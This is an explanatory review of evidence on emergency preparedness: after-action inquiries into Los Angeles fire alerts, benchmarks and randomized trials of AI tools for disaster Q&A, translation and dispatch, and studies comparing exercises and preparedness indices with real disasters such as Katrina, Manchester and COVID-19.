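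### How far to trust the inquiries

Organizations commission many of these reports about themselves. Los Angeles County's *LA County Releases After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* states that the review did not set out to assess blame, which may have led the 147 people McChrystal Group interviewed to speak more openly. According to the county's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports*, the county's lawyers retained the firm, and the state's attorney general has opened an investigation into the county's response. The county therefore had reasons to prefer findings about systems and budgets to findings about particular decisions.

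The review also left out the false alert of January 9. KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* reports two explanations for the omission: the alert concerned a different fire, and Garcia's office had already covered it. But Garcia's office had suggested that McChrystal Group investigate the cause further. County agencies saw a draft before publication, though a county spokeswoman said they made no substantive changes. The city of Los Angeles and the state emergency office were among those that declined interviews. This weakens the review's conclusion, which Los Angeles County (2025) repeats in its summary, that the gap in the change to Genasys did not appear to cause significant issues during the fires.

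Suppliers have their own interests when they explain a failure. Garcia's office called the false alert a software failure, while Genasys called it a breakdown in connectivity. They agree on most of the facts, including a network problem and a missing target area. They disagree about whether disaster software should cope with a bad connection, and a buyer has good reason to say that it should.

Memory is also unreliable. McChrystal Group first reported that a firefighter recalled suggesting, shortly before midnight, that commanders evacuate the foothills of Altadena. The group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) notes in a correction that text messages found later named only two zones, both already under evacuation orders, and did not mention Altadena. An automatic log of requests and approvals would have settled the question immediately, and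 an organization testing an AI tool should keep one from the start.

Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. Investigators know which neighbourhood burned, so an ambiguous report from that neighbourhood stands out to them. Commanders that night had no aircraft to show them the fire and were dealing with several emergencies at once. It is fairer to ask whether a check was reasonable before the event. It was clearly reasonable to have the night shift send a test alert, but not to expect anyone to predict that a network fault would erase one target area.

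The most serious limit of these reports is that they have no comparison cases. Nobody commissions an inquiry into a county that changed its software in three weeks and then had no major emergency. If most emergency offices have only a few people trained to send alerts, the fact that Los Angeles had four does not explain why its alerts were late. The change of software may even have helped, since alerts went out faster than under the old system. The reports also do not show that running the old and new systems in parallel for a year, as Riverside did, would have produced better results in the same fires. Testing this would require records from many counties, including the length of each trial and the time from request to alert in later emergencies.

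Organizations can also carry out a report's recommendations without fixing the problem. After the Woolsey fire of 2018, a review of Los Angeles County found weak coordination, infrequent training and alert tools that staff had not used enough. By 2022, according to a county supervisor, 80% of the review's recommendations were in place, yet the 2025 review found many of the same weaknesses. Citygate, the firm that later cleared the commanders in Altadena, had written the Woolsey report and helped the county carry out its recommendations. The county now runs monthly alert drills and had held a full-scale exercise by August 2026. Experiments would be needed to show whether such reviews and drills improve performance, but the county could already learn something by recording each month how many minutes pass between a commander's request and the alert.

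## Benchmarks and controlled trials of AI tools for emergency tasks

Researchers can create the comparison cases that inquiries into past disasters lack. In a benchmark, several AI models answer the same questions, and researchers check the answers against a key they prepared beforehand. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly choose which cases get help from the tool, so a clear difference in results is probably due to the tool. Benchmarks cost much less than trials, so an emergency office choosing a tool will mostly find benchmark scores and have to guess how well the tool will work when its own staff use it on a live call.

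### Looking up answers about disasters

*DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 3,000 questions. An LLM drafted most of the material from real disaster documents, and five researchers with experience in the field corrected it. The questions cover eight kinds of disaster, including floods, disease outbreaks and armed conflict. Two thirds are multiple-choice, and the rest need a written answer. For 200 of the written questions, the researchers split the ideal answer into separate facts and counted how many each model included.

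Each model answered under three conditions: from memory, with a passage containing the answer, and with that passage shuffled among four others that looked relevant but were not. The last condition imitates an ordinary document search.

| Model | Multiple choice: memory | Multiple choice: mixed passages | Multiple choice: right passage | Facts included: memory | Facts included: mixed passages | Facts included: right passage |
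|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.1% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 87.1% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.2% | 95.4% | 96.7% | 84.7% | 91.5% | 96.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 88.7% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 79.1% | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 80.3% | 89.8% | 98.1% | 72.9% | 69.7% | 89.7% |

Qwen-3-8B, a small open-weight model, matched GPT-5.2 on multiple-choice questions when it had the right passage. With the mixed passages, it answered only nine fewer of the 2,000 questions correctly. A town office that wants a fallback on its own machines may lose little by using a small model to look things up, provided it keeps its plans and guidance in good order.

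Chen and colleagues write that performance "degrades sharply" when irrelevant passages are present. Multiple-choice scores fell by only one to eight percentage points, but GPT-5.2's wrong answers rose from about 7 to 66. Gemma-7B's written answers contained fewer of the required facts when it was given the mixed passages than when it answered from memory, so connecting a weak model to a search tool can make its answers worse. Even GPT-5.2 sometimes left out figures that a situation report needs, such as the number of casualties.

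The models also ranked differently here than on MMLU-Pro, a widely used general test, so a general leaderboard is a poor guide for an emergency office. The ranking here will also go out of date quickly, because OpenAI and Google have already released stronger models than those at the top of the table.

In the mixed condition, the right passage was always included. During the first hours of a real disaster, nobody may have written it yet, and the best answer would be that the information does not exist. The benchmark does not score that answer. Its questions are also complete and in good English, whereas an official on the phone may ask an incomplete question about a situation that has changed since the last report. Chen and colleagues advise treating the scores as diagnostic signals and not as a guarantee that a model is ready for use.

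### Translation in a pandemic

*Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) compares Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 2,100 sentences, most about COVID-19, in 36 languages. Two automatic scores measure how closely each translation matches a human one. BLEU counts matching runs of words, and chrF++ also counts matching runs of letters. Bansal and colleagues call a system usable for a language if it scores at least 30 on BLEU and 45 on chrF++, and borderline if it reaches only one threshold.

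| Languages | Best system into English | Best system from English |
|---|---|---|
| Nine major languages, including French, Arabic and Swahili | Usable | Usable |
| Eight large Asian languages, including Bengali and Urdu | Usable | Usable for Malay, Burmese and Tagalog, otherwise borderline |
| Languages that aid organizations considered a priority in 2020, such as Somali and Tigrinya | Usable for about half | Usable only for Khmer and Lingala |

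A warning to residents must be translated from English into their language, which is usually the harder direction. The languages with the worst translations are also spoken where outbreaks are common. Of the African languages in the test, only Arabic, Swahili and Lingala had usable translations both to and from English. Epidemics and other biological disasters made up 32% of Africa's natural disasters between 1995 and 2022, a far higher share than on any other continent.

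Content filters caused some of the failures. OpenAI's filters blocked 27–28% of the Lingala sentences that its models were translating into English, and up to 34% of the Dinka ones, even though the sentences were about public health. The filters may have misclassified the sentences, or the models may have produced hateful mistranslations that the filters correctly blocked. When Bansal and colleagues excluded the blocked sentences, GPT-5.4's chrF++ score for Lingala rose from 39 to 51, so filtering accounted for much of its poor result. They saw no such blocks with Claude or Gemini.

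Other models' failures varied in how easy they were to notice. Claude declined to translate 62% of the Dinka sentences into English, often explaining that it did not know the language well enough. Such a refusal is useful because the duty officer then knows to call an interpreter. Gemini returned nothing for 79% of the sentences it was supposed to translate into Kanuri. When asked for Kurmanji Kurdish, GPT-5.4 and Gemini wrote Sorani Kurdish, which uses a different script, and an officer who reads neither could easily send out the wrong one.

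The services also changed over time. On the same sentences, Google's chrF++ score for translating Somali into English was 58 in 2023, 37 in 2025 and 59 in 2026. A test from 2023 would have greatly overstated the quality of these translations in 2025.

Human ratings give the automatic scores some support. Four people rated samples from seven combinations of system and language, and their ratings correlated closely with both scores. But seven combinations is a small number, and all the samples were translations into English. Nobody checked whether people could understand the translations from English, which matter most for warnings.

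High scores may also be inflated because the models saw the public test text, or a translation of it, during training. Microsoft's BLEU score for Spanish was 54 on scientific medical text but 33 on medical conversations that had never been public. The conversations contain only 104 sentences and may be harder to translate, so the gap doesn't establish that the models had seen the public text. An office can avoid the problem by testing with its own unpublished messages.

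### Judging how urgent a message is

A readable translation can still change how urgent a message sounds. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, machine-translated 100 invented emergency messages into 29 languages and had Llama 3.2, a small open-weight model, rate the urgency of each on a six-step scale. It rated one message, about a major gas leak requiring immediate evacuation, "Critical" in English and Indonesian, "Medium" in Chinese, "Low" in Marathi and "Not Urgent" in Amharic. In 16 of the 30 languages, it failed to give a valid rating for more than a fifth of the messages.

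This is good evidence against using a small model to sort messages in many languages. It is weak evidence about larger models, because Llama 3.2 officially supports only eight languages and Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested no other model on this task. The model also read machine translations, so a bad rating could come from a bad translation or from the model's own error.

The paper has weaker evidence for its claim that people, by contrast, rated urgency consistently. Eight graduate students rated the messages, and each message received only one rating in each language, so differences between students can't be distinguished from differences between languages. The published table of changed ratings also fits the claim poorly, because it shows no message keeping a "Critical" rating from English to translation, for the students or for the model.

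Ticona and Anastasopoulos also tested four open-weight models on the pandemic sentences. On a version of BLEU, the best score was only 17 for translation into Tigrinya and 21 for Sorani Kurdish. Some scores are hard to believe. NLLB-200, Meta's translation model, scored 45 for Nigerian Fulfulde and 6 for Latin American Spanish, although Bansal and colleagues found no usable system for translating into or out of Fulfulde. Mislabelled languages would explain this, though nothing in the paper confirms it. An aid agency that needs a particular language should run its own test before relying on these figures.

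### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

None of these tests includes a person who has to act on the output. Copenhagen's emergency medical service offers an unusually good comparison, because researchers tested the same software there first on recordings and then in a randomized trial with working dispatchers.

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the patient needs chest compressions within minutes. A dispatcher who recognizes the arrest can tell the caller how to give them. In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) tested software from the Danish company Corti that transcribes calls and estimates the probability of an arrest. They ran it on 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned an arrest. The software detected more of the arrests than the dispatchers had, and its median detection time was 44 seconds,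 compared with 54 for the dispatchers.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in which software analyzed live calls between September 2018 and December 2019. When the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, random assignment determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The trial compared two groups of confirmed arrests, 318 with an alert and 336 without one.

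| Measure | Recorded calls | Live calls |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests the software detected | 84.1% | 85.0% |
| Arrests dispatchers detected | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| Other calls the software correctly ignored | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Software alerts that were correct | 20.9% | 17.8% |
| Flagged arrests recognized by dispatchers who saw an alert | Not tested | 93.1% |
| Flagged arrests recognized by dispatchers who saw none | Not tested | 90.5% |

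The software did as well live as on the recordings, but its alerts made little difference to the dispatchers' performance. The gap between 93.1% and 90.5% was not statistically significant (P = 0.15). Dispatchers in both groups took about 1.7 minutes to recognize an arrest, and the two groups gave chest compression instructions about equally often.

Part of the explanation is that the trial could include only arrests that the software had flagged. These were easier to recognize than the rest, and dispatchers without alerts already caught 90.5% of them. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, which was impossible because dispatchers would have had to recognize more than 100% of the arrests. The result is compatible with anything from slight harm to an improvement of about seven points, which would be a large share of the arrests that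 dispatchers missed without alerts.

Dispatchers also had reasons to ignore the alerts. More than four in five were false, and the researchers concluded afterwards that they should have trained staff more. On average, dispatchers recognized an arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared. In the other group, where alerts were hidden, recognition came 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared, so showing it gained about two seconds.

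The software also processed only 75% of the calls, because the servers were too small. Its accuracy on those calls does not account for the arrests in the calls it missed. If it detected 85% of arrests in the calls it processed, it detected about 64% of all arrests, fewer than the dispatchers did on their own.

A rough calculation shows how a large advantage on recordings can become a small one in practice:

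gain = arrests that only the software catches × share of calls it processes × share of misses that an alert corrects

On the recordings, the software caught 117 of the 918 arrests that dispatchers had missed, or 12.7%. It processed 74.7% of live calls. In the trial, alerts cut the dispatchers' misses from 9.5% to 6.9% of flagged arrests, which is a reduction of about 27%. Multiplying the three gives

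0.127 × 0.747 × 0.27 ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6 extra arrests recognized per hundred. The recordings had suggested 11.6. The inputs come from different years, and the true value of the last one could be zero, but the calculation also shows where to look for improvement. Larger servers alone would raise the gain by a third. Training dispatchers to respond to alerts could raise it much more, at the cost of sending more ambulances to false alarms. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that obeying every alert would have added 2.7% to the number of ambulances sent out with lights and sirens.

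### What has followed in emergency dispatch

The Copenhagen software is now eight years old. Speech recognition and language models have improved enormously since then, but the evidence on how dispatchers use such tools has grown much more slowly. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) searched for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found 18, of which only two were randomized trials, including the Copenhagen trial. Eleven developed a new model and tested it on past data, but none of these tested the model on independent data from elsewhere.

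That omission matters because emergency centres differ widely in how often they recognize cardiac arrests. *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia* reports that in 2016 dispatchers recognized 71% of them in Copenhagen, 83% in Stockholm and 96% in Oslo. Software that helps in Copenhagen could therefore add almost nothing in Oslo.

The other randomized trial had a slightly better result. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied cases in two Swedish regions where two or more low-priority patients were waiting for the same ambulance. Some were sicker than they seemed. The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button, and in a random half of cases the screen then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. Ambulance crews later measured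 each patient's vital signs, such as pulse and breathing, which showed who had been sickest.

With the tool, dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the sickest patient 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.5% without it (P = 0.047). The evidence is weak, since Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias and the researchers stopped after 1,245 of the 1,500 planned cases because one of them needed the results for a doctoral thesis. Still, the improvement of 5.8 percentage points is close to the 5 points that pilot data and a simulation had suggested.

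The design of the tools may explain some of the difference between the Swedish and Copenhagen results. The Swedish dispatchers consulted their tool when they had to choose which patient to send the ambulance to, whereas the Copenhagen software interrupted dispatchers during calls and was usually wrong. Two trials are too few to be sure, especially as they measured different things.

Stroke recognition software is at the stage cardiac arrest software had reached in 2019. On calls from 2021, a Danish system detected 63% of strokes, compared with 52.7% for call handlers, according to NeuroNews' *AI tool outperforms human emergency call handlers in identifying stroke*. In *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested a Norwegian model that combines the call with the patient's medical records. It detected 81.0% of strokes and correctly ruled out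 79.6% of other calls. It also flagged 9 of 14 strokes that the emergency centre in Bergen had missed.

These figures come from a set of calls in which 23% of the patients had a stroke, a far higher share than in real calls. The Bergen centre handles about 56,000 calls a year and is the first to assess roughly 415 stroke patients. At the tested accuracy, the model would flag about 336 of them and raise more than 11,000 false alarms, or about 34 for every stroke it found. Iversen and colleagues had not yet adjusted the threshold at which the model raises an alarm, and a stricter one would reduce the false alarms but miss more strokes. Dispatchers in Copenhagen largely ignored a system with fewer than five false alarms for each cardiac arrest, so the expected number of false alarms should be calculated before any live test.

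### When the public uses the model

Trained staff used the tools in both dispatch trials. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied people without medical training. They gave 1,298 participants medical scenarios drawn from a set of ten and asked what the condition might be and what they would do about it. They randomly assigned each participant either to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use any other source they liked.

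The models identified the conditions well when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did not. Bean and colleagues conclude that the public is better off with an online search or its own judgement. The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. According to a Nature Asia press release on the study (2026), participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading answers. Neither existing benchmarks nor simulated users had predicted these problems.

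The participants were only imagining an illness, and the models date from 2024. A newer model might ask for the missing details, but the difficulty is likely to remain because people who do not know what is wrong cannot tell which details matter. Lee and colleagues describe a later analysis of the Copenhagen software's mistakes that found a similar problem. The software often missed a cardiac arrest because the caller described the symptoms misleadingly or reported that the patient was breathing normally.

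A benchmark question usually contains everything needed to answer it, because its writer knew the answer. An emergency office that plans a chatbot for residents should therefore test it with people who do not know the answer. The office could, for example, show them a short video of a chemical spill and let them describe what they saw to the chatbot in their own words.

The same caution applies to tools that have been tested only on simulated callers. UC San Diego's *AI Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes a test of how well general models give instructions for chest compressions. The models covered between 79% and 97% of the basic steps, but on average only 70% of the finer points, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions. The researchers then built ChatCPR, a specialized agent, to correct these faults. It scored 100%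 in the same scenarios, which shows that they fixed the faults they had found. A fairer test would use new scenarios, and a much harder one would use a frightened person following the instructions over speakerphone.

### When a test result carries over

The accuracy of the Copenhagen software is the clearest example here of a laboratory result that held up on live calls. The later analysis of its errors again found nearly the same detection rate, 84.5%. Conditions were favourable because cardiac arrests were frequent enough to supply hundreds of cases, a national registry showed which calls had involved one, and the detection rate did not depend on the dispatcher. The live calls also came from the same city and emergency number as the recordings.

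Weather forecasting has similar advantages. A hurricane's actual path shows within days how far off each forecast was, so forecasters can score a model on past seasons and then check it in the next one. But these scores measure only the accuracy of the forecast, not whether officials order an evacuation in time.

Few emergency tasks offer all of these conditions. Major cyberattacks are rare, and the correct answer may stay in dispute for months. Most tools also have a user, so a trial for these tasks is most informative if it measures what the user does, such as which patient they send the ambulance to or when they issue the warning. Participants should be the people who will be on duty, with the same amount of training they will have had in a real emergency.

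A trial should also use the ordinary mix of cases, because a tool whose alerts are mostly right when a quarter of the calls are strokes may give mostly false alarms when fewer than one in a hundred are. It should compare staff using the tool with the same staff working without it. Before starting, the organizers need to know how many cases those staff now get wrong, since that limits how much any tool can help. The results should include every case, even those in which the server was down or a filter blocked the request.

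A call centre could meet most of these conditions for a translation tool without a large research budget. Over three months, software could randomly assign each caller who speaks little English to the AI tool or the usual telephone interpreter, with an interpreter standing by in case the tool fails. The centre would record how many seconds it takes to learn the address and the problem, and bilingual reviewers who do not know the purpose of the trial would check a sample of recordings for dangerous mistakes. Results for Spanish would probably come quickly, but there would be too few calls in rare languages, so the centre would have to add staged ones.

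Such a trial would still take place on ordinary days. The Copenhagen dispatchers dealt with one caller at a time, and the Swedish trial involved a shortage of ambulances but no disaster. When a flood brings ten times the usual number of calls, staff might rely on a tool they had previously ignored, or have no time to look at it. Researchers have to use exercises to study staff and tools under that kind of load, because they cannot plan a trial around a real flood.

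## Comparing exercises with the real incidents that followed

Exercises can subject staff and tools to the workload of a disaster, but researchers can check whether the results predict real performance only when a real incident happens to follow. The few existing studies cover hospitals and governments, and none involves an AI tool. They are also observational, since nobody has randomly assigned hospitals to rehearse before an attack.

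### The Manchester Arena bombing

On May 22, 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment. The region's health services had rehearsed for something very similar two months earlier. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop exercise in which 108 people, mainly commanders, discussed how to handle about 400 casualties from two incidents. Exercise Socrates followed a week later and ran in real time, with 187 simulated casualties from a bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport. Both exercises tested a new draft plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take.

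Skryabina and colleagues later surveyed health staff who had responded to the Manchester bombing or to one of two attacks in London that year. Of the 86 who replied, 79 had worked on the Manchester response and 36 had taken part in a recent exercise.

| Survey answer | Had exercised | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of their own training | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Average rating of their own response | 4.06 | 3.94 |
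| Average rating of their organization's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Were clear about their main role | 92% | 90% |
| Followed the major incident plan | 79% | 79% |
| Understood how the plan's limitations would be addressed | 89% | 62% |

Of the 18 main comparisons, only the rating of personal training differed clearly (P = 0.001). The difference is too strong to attribute to the number of comparisons, but it is also the least surprising result, because people who have had extra training will tend to say they were better trained. People who had taken part in exercises did not rate their own response significantly higher than those who had not. The survey included so few people that it could have missed a real benefit, and its result is compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to an advantage of about half a point.

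Interviews with 21 of the Manchester staff suggest why comparing individuals might show so little. One said that commanders adopted the draft plan on the night because Socrates had given them confidence in it. Ambulance controllers then did not have to phone each hospital to ask how many patients it could take. Another had learned in the exercise to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries. Staff who supplied blood had fixed some basic faults exposed by the exercise. These changes helped everyone on duty, including staff who had missed the exercises, so the second group in the survey was a poor control group.

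When asked directly, 24 of the 28 Socrates participants said the exercise had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of the 13 Elsa participants. This is weak evidence for real-time exercises like Socrates over discussions like Elsa, because some people attended both and only five of those surveyed had attended Elsa alone.

Skryabina and colleagues call their findings "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response, which is too strong for a study of people's opinions about their own work. They acknowledge that they relied on self-reports and that the people who chose to reply may have been unusual. They do not discuss recall bias, although the survey opened 11 weeks after the bombing and stayed open until December. By then, somebody who had made a good decision might easily have credited the exercise for it. Three of the five researchers worked for the government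 department that had delivered the exercises, though not on the delivery teams.

Most of the replies came from hospital staff, and the study did not cover the police and fire services. The public inquiry into the attack, chaired by Sir John Saunders, was much harsher about those services in its 2022 report. Fire crews reached the arena more than two hours after the explosion, and an overloaded police duty officer did not tell the other services what they needed to know. Hospitals in the same city had benefited from an exercise, but the police repeated a failure exposed by another one, Winchester Accord, which had shown in May 2016 that one officer could not do everything the police plan required.

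### What most studies measure

Skryabina's earlier review, *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (2017), analysed 86 studies, about three quarters of them American. Right after an exercise, participants usually knew more about the plans and felt more confident. Organizations most often reported finding gaps in their plans. Only a few studies examined whether exercises affected a real response, and the review could not show whether the improvements lasted.

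Later reviews found much the same. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, 2023) covered 29 papers, which most often evaluated exercises with questionnaires, debriefs and written tests. The review found no evidence that exercises have a long-term effect on how well organizations prepare for public health emergencies. *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events* (Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach, 2022) selected 22 studies from 6,883 titles, all on rehearsals for events with many injured people and none a randomized trial. It also considered the Manchester survey and concluded that any difference in performance between staff who had taken part in exercises and those who had not "remains elusive".

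*Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, a review by Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, is more optimistic. It covers 36 studies of live exercises and of cheaper simulations that use symbols on whiteboards to represent patients, as Socrates did. It concludes that the cheaper simulations teach similar lessons and that the learning carries over to real emergencies. But 17 of the studies relied on observation or debriefs of the exercise itself, and five gave no evaluation method. The review is reasonable evidence that an office can find gaps without hiring actors and ambulances, but it provides little evidence on whether either format improves a real response.

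Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger (2013) come closest to measuring performance in *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance*. They scored hospitals during a statewide tabletop exercise about a hazardous chemical. Hospitals that had taken part in at least three exercises in the previous three years scored significantly higher than the others. A hospital's size, its teaching status and how much training its staff had attended made no significant difference.

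An objective score is better evidence than people's reports of how confident they feel. But the score measured performance in another exercise, and hospitals that run exercises often may only get better at exercises. Well-run hospitals may also choose to run more exercises, so good management could explain both the exercises and the scores.

Drills with AI tools could produce the same kinds of weak evidence. Staff might say afterwards that they feel confident using a translation model, and might score better in the next drill because they remember which menu to open. Neither result would show that they can issue a correct warning during a flood.

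### Two disasters that officials had rehearsed

In July 2004, FEMA and the state of Louisiana brought about 300 officials together in Baton Rouge to plan for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, a slow hurricane pushed water over the levees and flooded New Orleans. The officials spent several days drafting plans for rescue, shelter and medical care. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded the city.

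Some of the numbers in Pam's scenario were close to Katrina's. Madhu Beriwal, whose company had designed the scenario, compared the two for a Senate committee in 2006. The scenario had about 55,000 people in public shelters before the storm arrived, compared with about 60,000 before Katrina. It had nearly 790,000 people losing electricity, compared with about 880,000 in Louisiana the day after Katrina struck. But the scenario had more than 60,000 deaths, while Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people, largely because far more residents left beforehand than the planners had assumed.

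A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) that the authorities had only partly carried out the lessons of the Pam exercise. Everyone involved knew that many residents had no car. A state plan of April 2005 made Louisiana's transportation department responsible for evacuating them, but the Senate's investigators found that the department had made no arrangements by the time Katrina struck.

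In Britain's Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people had to manage the seventh week of a simulated severe influenza pandemic. The official report described the country's plans and capability as "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It also cast doubt on whether social care could support all the patients hospitals would discharge to free beds. In the spring of 2020, hospitals discharged thousands of patients to care homes, many without a test for COVID-19, and the homes struggled to protect their residents.

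According to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the government had completed only eight of Exercise Cygnus's 22 recommendations when the COVID-19 pandemic began. The Inquiry's first report (2024) found that preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from pandemic planning. The completed work included draft emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, which the government used as a basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020.

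Even if the government had carried out every recommendation, the country would still have been unprepared in important ways. Cygnus started in the seventh week, when the virus was already everywhere, so nobody practised stopping it from spreading. The Inquiry criticized British planning in general for concentrating on influenza and on coping with a pandemic instead of preventing one. Exercise Alice, a smaller coronavirus exercise earlier in 2016, had raised quarantine and contact tracing, but it did not lead to a system that could trace contacts nationally.

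### Predicting problems and predicting performance

Pam and Cygnus both identified problems that later occurred, but neither predicted how well anyone would perform. The Pam figures came from a computer model of a storm, and the officials in Baton Rouge were writing plans, so there was no performance to score. Cygnus produced a general conclusion that the country was not ready, but no estimate of how long a hospital would take to find more beds.

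An exercise can correctly predict a problem even if it is wrong about performance. If a drill shows that the only administrator of an AI account is off at weekends, that will still be true during a real attack on a Sunday unless somebody changes it. The time staff took to finish the drill is much less likely to match a real incident, because it depended on how hard the scenario was, who was on duty and how much else they had to do.

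Famous cases make even the first kind of prediction look better than it is. People remember Pam because Katrina followed it, and they have forgotten hundreds of exercises whose warnings never came true. Some findings are also so general that they are almost certain to come true. Ledbury and colleagues sorted the lessons of their 22 studies into 11 themes, including communication, resources and crowd control, and found that the themes overlapped with the lessons of real events. But an experienced planner could have written "communication will break down" without holding an exercise. Specific findings are more impressive, such as that nobody knows where to find the key to a cupboard or how to turn on the water in a decontamination tent. Ledbury and colleagues give both as reasons to carry out each step of an exercise instead of pretending to.

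An organization could measure how well its exercises predict problems. Suppose a hospital's exercise identifies 20 specific faults that the hospital does not have time to fix, and a real incident a month later reveals 15 faults, 9 of which the exercise had identified. The exercise predicted 60% of the faults in the incident (9 of 15), and 45% of its predictions came true (9 of 20). Before the exercise, the hospital should also ask two experienced managers to write down what they expect to go wrong. If their list included 8 of the 15 faults, the exercise added very little. None of the studies described here makes this comparison, although it would take almost no extra work.

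### Preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths

Unlike local disasters, COVID-19 tested nearly every country at about the same time. Two sets of preparedness scores already existed. The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, uses public information to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The other scores come from Joint External Evaluations, a voluntary process organized with the World Health Organization (WHO) in which outside experts help a country assess its capacities in 19 technical areas. Both are mostly inventories of laws, laboratories and plans, so they are more like checklists than exercises.

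In the first comparisons, higher preparedness scores did not go with fewer deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared both scores with COVID-19 deaths up to July 1, 2020. Countries with higher scores had somewhat more deaths per million people, with correlations of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the evaluation. After adjustment for other factors, neither score predicted deaths, but the age of the population did. Each extra percentage point of people aged 65 or over was associated with a 10% higher death rate. The United States, which had the highest index score in the world, was among the countries with the most deaths. According to *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, WHO's own assessment in April 2021 also found no correlation between the evaluation scores of 100 countries and their outcomes.

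Part of the explanation is that well-prepared countries count their dead more completely. They also tend to be richer and to have older populations, and COVID-19 is far more dangerous to old people. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows the effect of correcting for these two factors in turn. The figures below cover the first 300 days after each country's first reported case and account for income.

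| Deaths used | Change in death rate with a 10% higher index score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Officially reported | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Corrected for missing data | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Corrected for missing data and age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no change |

The result also depends on the date of the comparison. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) followed major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths (−0.55). In *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) attribute much of the early result to older populations, misclassified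 deaths and the earlier arrival of the virus in some countries.

The largest correction so far comes from Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, who studied 183 countries. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes beyond the number expected in normal years, which include COVID-19 deaths that nobody diagnosed. They then calculated, for each country,

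mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the US rate.

A country with many old people has a larger denominator, so having an older population no longer makes its result look worse. The correlation between index scores and excess death rates was 0.11 before this adjustment and −0.39 after it, meaning that better-prepared countries tended to have moderately lower death rates. The association remained when the researchers took national income into account.

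The result depends on whose death estimates one uses. Ledesma and colleagues took theirs from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When they repeated the analysis with estimates from WHO and from *The Economist*, the association with the index disappeared. They argue that the other two rely more on officially reported deaths. But many countries keep poor records of deaths, so all three fill the gaps with statistical models, and nobody can check which is right. The team also included staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index, although the team published the unfavourable results too.

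Wealth and good government may explain much of what remains. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 countries with complete monthly records of deaths. Higher index scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the association was weaker when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, and was not statistically significant in most years. The sample has few poor countries, and splitting it leaves small groups, so the study could have missed a modest effect. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) compares American states, which differ less than countries do, and reports mixed results for two other indices. Higher scores first went with more reported deaths, and later, for one index, with fewer excess deaths.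 The other associations were not significant.

New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre reports that the index predicted outcomes in places that are not islands, but that islands, which can close their borders more easily, followed a very different pattern.

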